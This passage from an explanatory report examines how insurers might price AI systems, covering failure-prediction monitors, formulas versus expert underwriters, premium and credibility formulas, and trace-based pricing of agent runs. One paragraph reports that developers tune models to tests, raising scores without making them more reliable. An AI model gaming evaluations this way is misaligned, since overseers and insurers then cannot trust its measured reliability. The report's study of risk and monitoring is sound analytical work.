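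Checking a random tenth of the refunds would catch about 20 mistakes and save $20,000. Checking every refund would cost $50,000 and save $200,000. At these prices, the human checks are well worth paying for, and the monitor adds little. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.84 would be worth having, because it would catch about 106 mistakes in the same number of checks.

A company could also move the check to the end of the run, just before the agent does something irreversible. In the research tasks, Li and colleagues flagged every finished run with a stated confidence below 90%. This caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Restarting doubtful runs after they finished worked better than interrupting them midway. A web search is easy to restart because it changes nothing. A refund agent would have to prepare the payment and wait for approval,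 and nobody has shown that its final confidence would be as informative.

### Does this hold outside coding?

Most of the repeated-attempt data comes from software repair, where tests clearly show whether an attempt succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked part of their argument on 10,832 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, which covers airlines, shops and telecoms. Differences in task difficulty alone could again produce a high pooled AUROC, up to 0.94–0.98 with the true failure rates known and 0.75 to 0.90 when each run was predicted from the other attempts at the same task. Pooled scores are therefore misleading outside coding as well, but this check didn't test whether monitors also fail there.

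The best evidence that error-prediction models can succeed comes from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026). The researchers collected 50 attempts at each task from three models, in customer service, function calling and simulated clinical diagnosis. They turned every action and result into an embedding and trained classifiers on about 33 graded attempts at the same task. On complete runs, the best classifier for each model and benchmark separated successes from failures on the same task with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

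A prediction made after a run ends comes too late to prevent a loss, so Gill and colleagues also trained a version for unfinished runs. It predicted an outcome only when it was at least 90% confident.

- In customer service, it made a call on 45% of runs before they ended, and 84% of those calls were correct.
- In function calling, it made a call on 37%, with 90% correct.
- In clinical diagnosis, it was near chance.

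These results are much better than those for coding monitors. Stopping the runs at those points saved 20% of all steps in customer service and 16% in function calling. But if the stopped runs were of typical length, they were already more than halfway through, and by then an agent may have sent a payment. The method also needs several graded successes and failures on the same task, so it might suit an agent that processes one standard form thousands of times, but not one that receives a new problem every day. The experiment left out tasks on which the first ten attempts all succeeded or all failed.

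Failures may be harder to predict in some other kinds of work than in coding. Li and colleagues found that halfway through command-line tasks, agents' stated confidence predicted the outcome with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, higher than in web research. They suggest that an agent that has changed files is more committed to its course than one that has only read web pages. A refund agent also changes records, so it might resemble the coding agents, although these scores also pool different tasks.

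The pricing argument applies more easily to other kinds of work, because for any task it relies on averaging over many runs and having the right failure rates. A monitor's ability to prevent losses seems to depend more on the task. An insurer asked to give a discount for a monitor could request its AUROC on repeated attempts at the client's own tasks, measured after a fixed number of steps. Measuring at a percentage of the run's length overstates how well the monitor would perform in use, because nobody knows during a run how long it will last. Automata scored 0.630 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested it a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

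## When does a statistical formula judge risk better than an expert?

Suppose an error predictor estimates the support assistant's error rate at 2%, but an experienced underwriter expects more mistakes because she has read the client's refund rules and finds them confusing. The insurer has to decide which estimate to base the premium on. Psychologists call this problem clinical versus statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head, while statistical prediction uses an explicit rule, such as an equation, that always gives the same answer for the same facts.

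### What the comparisons found

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, set out the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed 20 studies. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, report that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of them. In one early study, a clerk with a two-variable equation predicted students' college grades at least as well as counsellors who had interviewed them.

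Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and far more accurate in roughly a third of comparisons, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians did better in at most 5% of the 136 studies. The rest split almost evenly between wins for the formula and ties.

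Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, and in the most rigorous of these, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. For predicting violent or criminal behaviour, the advantage was 17%.

These gains are modest. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the advantage in the larger review as small but consistent, at 0.12 standard deviations. But a formula costs almost nothing to run on each new case, so an insurer with thousands of cases might prefer it even if it were only as accurate as an expert.

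### Copies that beat the original

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg tested whether a formula could beat the expert it was copying. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used patients' scores on a personality test to judge whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements, without using the actual diagnoses. Each model weighted the 11 test scores the way the psychologist seemed to. For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the model predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist did.

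Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried models that were not copied from anyone's judgments. In some, they chose the weights at random but kept the direction of each factor, so a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. In others, they gave every factor the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

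| Prediction | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

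The judges' result in the last row is based on only the 23 of 111 students who had comparable ratings from the admissions committee. Still, random weights predicted better than the human judges in every row. Exact weights matter less than one might expect, because formulas that use the same factors in the same direction tend to agree. For example, if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80.

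Equal weights can beat fitted ones when data are scarce. Dawes puts the threshold at 15 to 20 observations per factor. An insurer that rates AI products on ten factors, such as how much money an agent can move and how often a person checks its work, would therefore need 150 to 200 products with known outcomes before fitted weights were worth using. Until then it could put the factors on a common scale and add them up.

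That total would only rank the products. Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most of the decisions he discusses involve choosing the best from a list, such as applicants for a fixed number of places. A premium also depends on the level of risk, which a ranking doesn't show.

### Consistency, weights and feedback

Researchers use an equation called the lens model to separate the reasons for a judge's success or failure. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give it as

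*r* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₛ*²) × √(1 − *Rₑ*²).

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. *Rₑ* measures how well a linear formula can predict the outcomes from the available facts. *Rₛ* measures how closely a linear formula can reproduce the judge's predictions, so it falls if the judge treats similar cases differently. *G* measures how closely the two formulas' predictions match, which indicates whether the judge uses roughly the right weights. *C* reflects valid knowledge that neither formula captures.

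With invented values of 0.9 for *G*, 0.6 for *Rₑ*, 0.8 for *Rₛ* and zero for *C*, the judge's correlation with the outcomes is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. A linear copy of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its *Rₛ* is 1 and its correlation is 0.54. To match the copy, the judge would need enough extra knowledge to raise *C* to about 0.23.

Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies and found that models copied from human judges usually predicted better than the judges themselves, most clearly when the outcome was objective. They found no clear evidence that the gain depended on whether the judges were experts or novices. One of the exceptions came from insurance, where sixteen agency managers predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.08 higher for the managers than for the models copied from them. The managers seem to have known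 something about salesmen that a weighted sum did not capture.

Underwriters can price the same risk very differently. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. The premiums from a typical pair differed by 55% of their average, about five times what executives had expected. With a gap that size, one underwriter might quote $43,500 and another $76,500 for the support assistant in the earlier example, whose premium was $60,000. The lower quote would not cover the $40,000 of expected claims and $10,000 of fixed expenses. The two errors would not cancel out, because a client who sees both quotes will accept the lower one.

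The study measured disagreement, not accuracy, and a formula can be consistently wrong. But whatever the right premium is, at least one of those two quotes is off by $16,500 or more.

An insurer could reduce disagreement among underwriters without a formula by averaging several independent quotes. If the underwriters' errors are unrelated, averages of four quotes vary half as much as single quotes. Mellers and colleagues report that nearly all the benefit of averaging forecasts of world events came from removing this random variation.

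People are also poor at combining facts that they are good at noticing. Dawes recounts a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

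Formulas do better partly because of feedback. A formula is fitted to every recorded outcome, whereas a professional may never find out what happened. Viljoen and colleagues describe two experiments in which untrained people estimated whether defendants would reoffend. In the first, they learned the answer after each of 50 predictions and did about as well as a commercial risk tool. In the second, participants who received no feedback did significantly worse than the tools. An underwriter is more like the participants without feedback, because a claim may arrive months after she sets the price, and a policy with no claims doesn't show that the price was right.

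### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case where anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The injury rules out the trip, but the equation has no term for broken legs because too few people in the data had one.

An underwriter might similarly learn that the client connected the support assistant to the payment system last week, so that it now sends refunds instead of describing the rules. A predictor trained on the assistant's old conversations would have no data on this change, so its estimate would be a poor guide to the new risk.

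Experts also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts, and 20 of them are wrong because of exceptional facts it doesn't take into account. It is right on 70% of the other 980, or 686 forecasts. An expert who overrules it only in the 20 exceptional cases raises the total to 706. If she also overrules it in 100 ordinary cases for worthless reasons, she spoils 70 correct forecasts and corrects 30 wrong ones. The total falls to 666, so the insurer would have done better using the formula alone. She breaks even with the formula at 50 overrides in ordinary cases.

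Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and that they might do better if they overruled it less often. An insurer could check whether its own underwriters overrule its formula too often by recording the formula's estimate, the underwriter's replacement and the reason for the change, then comparing both estimates with the eventual losses.

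People can also turn against a formula that outperforms them because they see its mistakes. Goldberg developed a formula for diagnosing neurosis and psychosis, and Dawes knew of no clinician who could beat it. A hospital in Ann Arbor nevertheless stopped using it because it made obvious errors. An error predictor will make obvious errors too. In the earlier illustration, even a fairly good one would flag mostly queries that the assistant answers correctly.

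### The case for experts

Much of the evidence that structured tools predict offending better than people do is old and weak. Viljoen and colleagues examined 46 primary studies behind this claim. Two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many didn't test anyone's prediction. They treated a decision to release a prisoner, for example, as a forecast that the prisoner would not reoffend, although officials may release prisoners for other reasons.

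This criticism weakened the case for formulas but did not overturn it. Researchers have since pooled 31 studies, covering 45,673 risk judgements, that directly compared tools with unaided judgement. The tools still predicted better, including after the researchers adjusted for weak study designs.

The case for expert judgment is stronger in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons of doctors with diagnostic rules, across 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses. The rule missed fewer in only two, and in both it raised more false alarms. This may be because doctors often learn within hours or days whether a diagnosis was right.

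That would fit the conditions that Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be predictable, and the expert needs a chance to learn its patterns. The two came from opposing camps, Kahneman known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying skilled professionals, so their agreement carries some weight.

The available results don't support another objection, that the studies tested the wrong experts and better ones would do better. Of Goldberg's 29 psychologists, five beat the equal-weights formula and none beat the formula with fitted weights. Bank loan officers, whose work is closer to underwriting, did better than most experts when they predicted bankruptcies. They sorted 74% of 60 firms correctly, against 72% for models of their judgments, although Goldberg later reversed that result by rescaling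 the data. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was enough to sort 80% correctly.

The best argument for expert judgment is that experts can use information nobody has written down. Dawes's claim covers comparisons in which both sides use "the same codable input variables", meaning facts that someone can turn into numbers. An underwriter who visits a client may notice that the engineers are afraid to report faults. If the data has no column for this, the usual comparison leaves out what she contributes. The insurer could ask her to score it from 1 to 5 and let a formula combine the score with everything else, as Dawes recommends, but that only works for things she knows to look for in advance.

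Formulas also need comparable cases. Mellers and colleagues give the example of the Syrian civil war, whose effects were hard to forecast by formula because it happened once and only loosely resembled earlier civil wars. People usually make such forecasts, with formulas as an aid. Combining the two can work better than either alone. In two six-month tournaments on the success of clinical trials for vaccines and treatments, a model that included human forecasts beat the statistical model on its own.

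### Can people predict an AI system's mistakes?

None of these studies involved an underwriter judging an AI system, and the evidence on how well people predict AI errors comes mostly from ordinary users. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model answered one question and judging how it would do on another. People generalized in consistent ways, much as they would about a person. Models don't always follow that pattern, and can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because one good answer had made people too confident about the next.

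People can misjudge whether a model's answer is right even when they can read it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) asked people to estimate whether a model's answers were right. They tended to overestimate its accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. The model's internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. However, the participants were at a disadvantage because they saw only the text, and the models are now old.

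A professional with a client's error logs would probably do better than these participants. We don't know whether she would beat an error predictor given the same logs. The older research suggests that she would not, at least for common errors, but it studied predictions about psychiatric patients and students, so applying it to software is an inference.

### Where a formula should suit AI, and where it may not

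The support assistant works under conditions that favoured formulas elsewhere. It handles a million similar queries a year, people can grade a sample of its answers, and the system stays the same between updates. The ability scales of Zhou and colleagues already follow Dawes's division of labour, since people chose the 18 demands to measure and a classifier combined the ratings. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting weights for 18 factors requires 270 to 360 graded answers. The assistant produces that many answers in roughly three hours, though grading them may take longer.

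An agent that negotiates only a few large contracts a year leaves a short record of dissimilar cases, and a bad contract may not cause a loss for years. Nobody can fit a reliable formula to such a record, but an underwriter can't learn much from it either. It would make sense for the insurer to ask several people for independent estimates and to charge more for the uncertainty.

Even for the support assistant, someone has to estimate how many claims the errors will cause and how much those claims will cost, until the insurer has enough claims of its own to combine with the prediction. Underwriters working alone could disagree on these estimates as widely as those at the company in *Noise* did.

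Not every automated estimate counts as a formula in Meehl's sense. A fitted classifier with fixed weights counts because it returns the same number for the same facts. A chatbot asked to name a premium may return different numbers on different days, or change its answer when a broker rewords the application. It could therefore bring back the inconsistency that made human judges less accurate than formulas. An insurer can easily test for this by submitting the same application 20 times.

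A new model release may make the error predictor unreliable for every case at once. In Meehl's broken-leg example, the equation failed for one professor but still worked for many other people. If the support assistant's provider replaces the underlying model overnight, the predictor's record describes a system that no longer answers any of the million queries.

An expert who learns of a broken leg knows which way to change the forecast, but an underwriter who learns of a new release does not, because the new model could be better or worse at refunds. She has good reason to distrust the formula's old error rate but little basis for her own estimate, since her experience also comes from the old model.

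The underwriter would do better to ask for newly graded answers than to guess. With 1,000 randomly chosen answers from the new version, and a test that raises a false alarm about one time in 20, the insurer would detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% about two times in three. The insurer can also automatically record the model's version with every query and suspend the old estimate whenever the version changes. The underwriter can then concentrate on changes that the version number doesn't record, such as the new connection to the payment system.

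## How would predicted errors become a premium?

An insurer cannot set a premium from a system's error rate alone, even if it knows that rate exactly. The insurer pays only when an error harms someone, that person makes a claim and the policy covers it.

### From an error to a payment

In the earlier example, one in 200 of the support assistant's errors led to a claim. The table splits that figure into two steps, again with invented numbers.

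| Step | What has to happen | In one year |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The assistant gives a wrong answer | 20,000 errors |
| Harm | The customer acts on it and loses money | 1,000 customers, or one error in 20 |
| Claim | The customer notices and asks the company for the money | 100 claims, or one harmed customer in ten |
| Payment | The policy covers the claim | $40,000, or $400 a claim |

A model can predict errors well and still predict losses poorly. Suppose half the queries concern delivery dates and half concern refunds. The assistant gets 3.6% of the delivery queries wrong, but those 18,000 errors lead to only ten claims because few people lose money over a late parcel. It gets 0.4% of the refund queries wrong, and those 2,000 errors lead to 90 claims.

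A perfect error predictor would give a delivery question nine times the error probability of a refund question. But the expected loss is 0.8 cents on a delivery question and 7.2 cents on a refund question. An insurer that charged in proportion to predicted errors would charge nine times as much for a delivery question as for a refund question, when it should charge one-ninth as much. The yearly total would still be right until the mix of questions changed. If the company moved 300,000 delivery questions to a tracking page, predicted errors would fall by more than half, but the expected loss would fall by only $2,400.

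Errors also differ enormously in cost, which a count of errors doesn't measure. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collects public cases to give a sense of scale. A chatbot error cost Air Canada $812. Lawyers who filed invented citations in a New York case paid a $5,000 penalty, and a faulty release of automated trading software cost Knight Capital $460 million in 2012.

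The size of the payment then depends on the contract. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, and a limit caps what the insurer pays. Xu and colleagues write the payment on a loss *S* as

(1 − *ρ*) × min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*),

where *D* is the deductible, *C* is the limit and *ρ* is the share of the remaining loss that the policyholder keeps. Suppose the support assistant's policy has a $250 deductible per claim and no sharing. If all 100 claims cost $400, the insurer pays $15,000. If half cost $100 and half cost $700, the average is still $400, but the insurer pays $22,500. It therefore needs to know how widely claims vary as well as their average.

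Someone also has to establish what caused the loss. Trout and colleagues discuss a policy that excludes errors originating in the foundation model. To apply the exclusion, a claims adjuster might have to rerun the customer's question on that model without the company's own software, then check the instructions and documents the company had supplied. Without good logs, the insurer and the company could dispute every claim. If half the support assistant's claims fell under the exclusion, the insurer's expected loss would be $20,000, even though the assistant made as many errors as before.

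### A price built from tests

Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurer, propose a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The first three factors give the expected loss. The probability comes from performance tests. Trout and colleagues consider these tests better in one respect than even mature claims tables, because a test measures the current version of one system, whereas a table averages over many systems and may describe versions no longer in use.

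Exposure means the amount of use. Insurers often approximate it with revenue, but two companies with the same revenue could send their assistants 10,000 and 1,000,000 queries a year. If the expected loss is four cents a query, their expected annual losses would be $400 and $40,000. In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch suggest charging per call or per decision instead.

The remaining factors adjust for the system's features and safeguards, its industry, and accumulation, the chance that one cause produces many claims at once. For the support assistant, the first three factors multiply to the same $40,000 as before. Suppose the insurer takes off 10% for good safeguards, adds 10% for the industry and 20% for accumulation, and wants a margin of 10% of the premium. The premium is then $40,000 × 0.9 × 1.1 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = $52,800. This excludes expenses, which have no separate term in the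 formula.

Because the factors multiply, small misjudgements compound. If severity, probability and the three adjustments are each 20% too high, the premium is two and a half times what it should be. An insurer could also count the same safeguard twice. If the company ran the performance test with its content filter switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects the filter, and a discount for the filter would make the premium too low.

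US property insurers already price on a technical score. They use a schedule that rates communities from 0 to 105.5 on emergency communications, fire service and water supply, and a better score lowers premiums. However, that schedule developed from one drawn up in 1915, so insurers have had more than a century of fires to compare it with.

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes a broader actuarial framework with five layers:

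1. An inventory of what the system does, how much it does and what it may change.
2. An assessment of controls, such as human approval and the ability to reverse an action.
3. A library of events that could cause losses.
4. An estimate of what each event would cost, from similar claims in lines such as cyber and professional liability.
5. A map of the suppliers that policyholders share.

In this framework, an error predictor could supply frequencies for some events in the library, such as wrong answers that harm a customer, but it would help little with an outage at the model's provider. Zhu emphasizes permissions. The same model poses little risk when it drafts replies for a person to approve and much more when it can send money, so an underwriter should ask what the model is allowed to do before asking how accurate it is. The framework has no fitted weights or prices, and Zhu presents it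 as a way to manage uncertainty while claims are scarce.

### What uncertainty costs

Some people in the insurance business doubt that current AI tests can be used to set premiums. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, believes the tests were not designed for underwriting. Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, says they show what a model can do under controlled conditions, whereas insurers want to know how and how often it fails. Developers also increasingly tune models to the tests, which can raise scores without making the models more reliable.

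Pocock, in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, raises the further problem of models that outsiders cannot test, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first released only to selected partners. Black-box prediction would partly solve this, because an insurer could grade the answers in its client's logs without access to the model, but only after the client had started using the system.

The consultant Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that underwriters need a measurable signal that correlates with the frequency of losses, corresponds to their expected size and works across a portfolio. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of a signal that does all three. A measured rate of invented answers, for instance, changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business setting.

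Pocock expects insurers to respond by charging extra for what they don't know. The support assistant's $60,000 premium included $4,000 for ordinary bad luck, but it was calculated as if the insurer knew the 2% error rate exactly. An estimate from 700 graded answers is typically off by about half a percentage point, which would change the expected loss by a quarter, or $10,000. If the insurer adds one standard deviation for both kinds of uncertainty together, the premium rises to about $67,500.

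If the insurer is also unsure how many errors lead to claims, and its estimate of one in 200 is typically off by half, the premium rises to about $81,000. A perfect error predictor would lower it only to about $78,000, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how many errors lead to claims.

Studying that step directly would be slow. The insurer would have to grade 200,000 answers to find about 4,000 wrong ones, then follow those up to see 20 claims. The company's ordinary business produces about 50 claims in six months with no grading, but those claims arrive only after the insurer has set its first price.

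Premiums also depend on how insurers charge for uncertainty, so two insurers could agree on the error rate and still quote very different premiums. The $60,000 premium is 1.5 times the expected loss. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected losses, severe losses, expenses and the cost of capital.

### How claims gradually replace the prediction

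Actuaries use credibility weighting to combine a starting estimate with a client's own claims:

new estimate = *Z* × claims experience + (1 − *Z*) × prediction, where *Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the amount of experience, in years for example, and *k* determines how quickly that experience outweighs the starting estimate. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) explains that, in the standard method, *k* is the ratio of two variances. The first measures how much a single client's losses vary by chance from year to year, and the second measures how much true average losses differ between clients. When the starting estimate is a prediction for each client, the second variance covers only the differences that the predictions missed.

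Morris (2026) notes in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* that an existing pricing model can supply the starting estimate. A new client has no history, so *Z* is 0 and the price depends entirely on the prediction.

A small shop that uses the same kind of assistant for 5,000 queries a year has an expected loss of $200 a year at four cents a query, equivalent to one $400 claim every two years. The variance of its yearly losses from chance alone is 0.5 × 400² = 80,000. If the insurer's predictions for such shops are typically off by half, or $100, the variance of those errors is 10,000 and *k* is 8. After two years, *Z* = 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%. If the shop had two claims in those two years, its losses averaged $400 a year, and the new estimate is 0.2 × $400 + 0.8 × $200 = $240. With no claims, it would be $160.

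For the original support assistant, with 1,000,000 queries a year and predictions that are also off by half, the same calculation gives a *k* of only 0.04, so the weight on claims grows much faster.

| Years of claims | Small shop | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 96% |
| 2 | 20% | 98% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.5% |

An error predictor is therefore most valuable for small clients, who have too few claims to show their risk reliably, and for new clients of any size. More accurate predictions also get more weight. If the predictions for small shops were typically off by a quarter instead of a half, *k* would be 32, and two years of claims would get only 6% of the weight.

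*k* is 40,000 queries for both clients. The standard method assumes that *k* is the same for every client, and Morris found that this assumption can fail badly. Fitting *k* separately by company size, using ten years of US commercial motor insurance results from 96 companies, gave values about 90 times larger for large companies than for small ones. A single *k* for all companies gave a typical small company's own record 16% of the weight, whereas the *k* fitted to small companies implied 85%.

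Morris's alternative lets the weight depend on the client's characteristics and gives recent years more influence. It reduced prediction error by 25%, with a plausible range from 7% to 42%. Those figures come from vehicle data from 1998 to 2007 and may not apply to software. An insurer of AI systems would still have the same reason to check whether one *k* suits all its clients.

Old claims can also mislead when the risk has changed. If the support assistant moves to a new model, the insurer might set *n* back to zero and return to a prediction, provided someone has checked the predictor on the new version. With a million queries a year, one month of claims would get about two-thirds of the weight, assuming customers claim promptly. The small shop's claims would get 1% of the weight after a month.

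### When it pays to prevent the error

A predictor that separates risky queries from safe ones can also reduce the loss. Suppose the support assistant errs on 0.5% of the safest 80% of its queries and on 8% of the remaining 20%, which again makes 2% overall. Assume this time that every error is equally likely to lead to a claim. The riskiest 20% of queries then account for $32,000 of the $40,000 expected loss.

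If the company sends those 200,000 queries to human reviewers who make no mistakes, the expected loss falls to $8,000. Review saves money only if it costs less than $32,000 ÷ 200,000 = $0.16 a query. A predictor that sorted queries this well would have an AUROC of about 0.81, which Zhou and colleagues achieved on tasks left out of training, so this level of accuracy is plausible. Keeping review under 16 cents a query is harder, because at $20 an hour that pays for about 29 seconds of a reviewer's time, hardly enough to read a question and look up a refund rule.

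If claims cost $4,000 each instead of $400, the company could spend up to $1.60, or nearly five minutes, reviewing a query. If the risky queries were mostly delivery questions whose errors led to a claim one time in 2,000, it could spend only 1.6 cents on each. The insurer and its client therefore need to know which errors are expensive before they decide what to review.

The client's decision to pay for review also depends on how much review lowers the premium. Under the rule that gave $60,000, the premium after review would be about $22,000. The $38,000 saving would cover reviews costing up to 19 cents a query. That is slightly more than the reduction in claims alone would justify, because the insurer would also charge less for bad luck and pay less commission. If the premium stayed at $60,000, review would save the client nothing on insurance.

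Schneider and Szpruch recommend bonus–malus pricing, which charges less for safer systems and more for riskier ones. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and nuclear insurers up to about 40% after engineering inspections. A 25% discount on a $60,000 premium is $15,000, or 7.5 cents for each reviewed query. If each review costs ten cents, the client would refuse it, even though it prevents more in claims than it costs. For the client to make the right decision, the discount has to be set according to the predicted saving in claims.

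### Pricing an agent's run from its trace

The same action by an agent can cost one client far more than another. Deleting a test file does no harm, but the same command on a bank's live records could be a disaster. Xu and colleagues therefore price each run separately, an approach they call trace-economic underwriting. Their unit of insurance is a customer-task-trace episode, which combines a particular customer, a kind of task, and the log of the agent's actions and messages (the trace).

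The method turns a trace into an expected payment with fixed rules:

1. It assigns each action to a class, such as read, write, send or delete.
2. It gives the action a score for irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for deleting it permanently. It multiplies this by a weighted sum of four other scores, for how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action happens and how clearly the log would show that it caused a loss.
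3. It combines the action scores into a risk score *R*, with 60% of the weight on their average and 40% on the average of the riskiest actions.
4. It converts *R* into a probability of loss, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(6*R* − 3)). The two constants can be refitted for each kind of work.
5. It calculates the expected payment, *L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)].

The last formula averages the earlier payment rule over possible losses *S* and multiplies the result by *p* and by *v*, a discount for losses that would be hard to trace to the agent.

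In one example, an agent repairs date-handling code and then converts a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The conversion overwrites real records and accounts for most of the risk score of 0.29, which corresponds to a 22% probability of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues add 5%, a $50 administrative charge and 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which gives a premium of $12,324.

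That is 42% of the amount at stake, so few customers would want the cover. But the same calculation shows which action is worth checking. Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs $80, which would be well worth paying before the conversion starts.

The method is limited to agents in a defined role, with fixed kinds of task and limited permissions, because an insurer can't compare runs that have little in common. The support assistant would qualify if it could only look up orders and issue refunds, but a general office agent that might book travel and then edit contracts would not.

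### How much of the gain is built in?

In 25,000 simulated runs, trace-based prices were off from the correct price by an average of $569, compared with $17,700 for a flat price charged to everyone using the same product. Most of this improvement probably comes from the way Xu and colleagues built the simulation.

The simulation gave each run a true probability of failure, then created the scores for the run's actions by adding random noise to that probability. Estimates from the trace therefore ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948. The correct price was the true probability multiplied by the average loss for that kind of task. The simulation did not model any role for customers or a claims department between a failure and the resulting loss.

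The flat price was also a weak baseline. Under the simulation's assumptions, a run costs about $75,000 on average in finance, $2,900 in coding, $1,300 in web and support work, and $290 in document work. An insurer could learn from an application form which of these a client does. Pricing by customer and task improved on the flat price in the simulation, and it is the fairer baseline for judging what the trace adds.

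Customers with low-risk work overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a run under the flat price, and in another simulation they left. The remaining customers were riskier on average, which pushed the price up further.

Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real runs by coding agents. They set the pricing rule using three types of customer and tested it on the fourth, where the error was between 69% and 99.6% lower than with a flat price. The agents' actions were real, but documented rules assigned the dollar loss for each run, and the price used some of the same inputs, including the risk score and the value of the assets exposed. A close match between the price and the assigned losses therefore shows that the rules are consistent, but not that they predict claims.

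An expert reviewed 300 of the labels and left 295 unchanged, but agreeing with a suggested label is easier than producing one independently. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning about the loss in only 54% of cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts and that their results are not final insurance rates.

On 5,000 real coding runs, the trace score predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.637, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tools reached 0.676. Neither predictor is strong. Giving up 0.039 of AUROC seems reasonable for a score that is easier to explain, since a customer or claims adjuster can see which action raised the price. The figures also appear to pool different tasks, so they may partly reflect which tasks are hard. In addition, a failed task is only a proxy for a loss that someone could claim.

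The relationship between activity and failure may even reverse for a support agent. In a small test on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that runs with little activity could fail because a policy stopped the agent from acting. A formula fitted to coding agents would have rated those runs as safe.

Review was expected to save more than it cost in 18.8% of the 1,000 real runs. Reviewing those runs cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool covered 25.7% of runs and reduced that average to $5,018. Accurate pricing alone did not change the average, because a premium only moves the cost to someone else.

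This result supports choosing reviews by expected loss instead of by type of tool. The 72% depends on the assigned losses and on an assumption about how much of each loss a review prevents. The same rules determined which runs were reviewed and how much money the reviews appeared to save.

An insurer could test the method properly by fixing the formula in advance, pricing a year of real runs and comparing the prices with the claims it eventually paid. It should also compare those claims with a simple tariff based on the customer, the task and the agent's permissions. If the trace-based prices were closer to the claims than the tariff was, the insurer would know that the traces were worth collecting.

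## Can tests forecast rare failures and losses that strike many customers at once?

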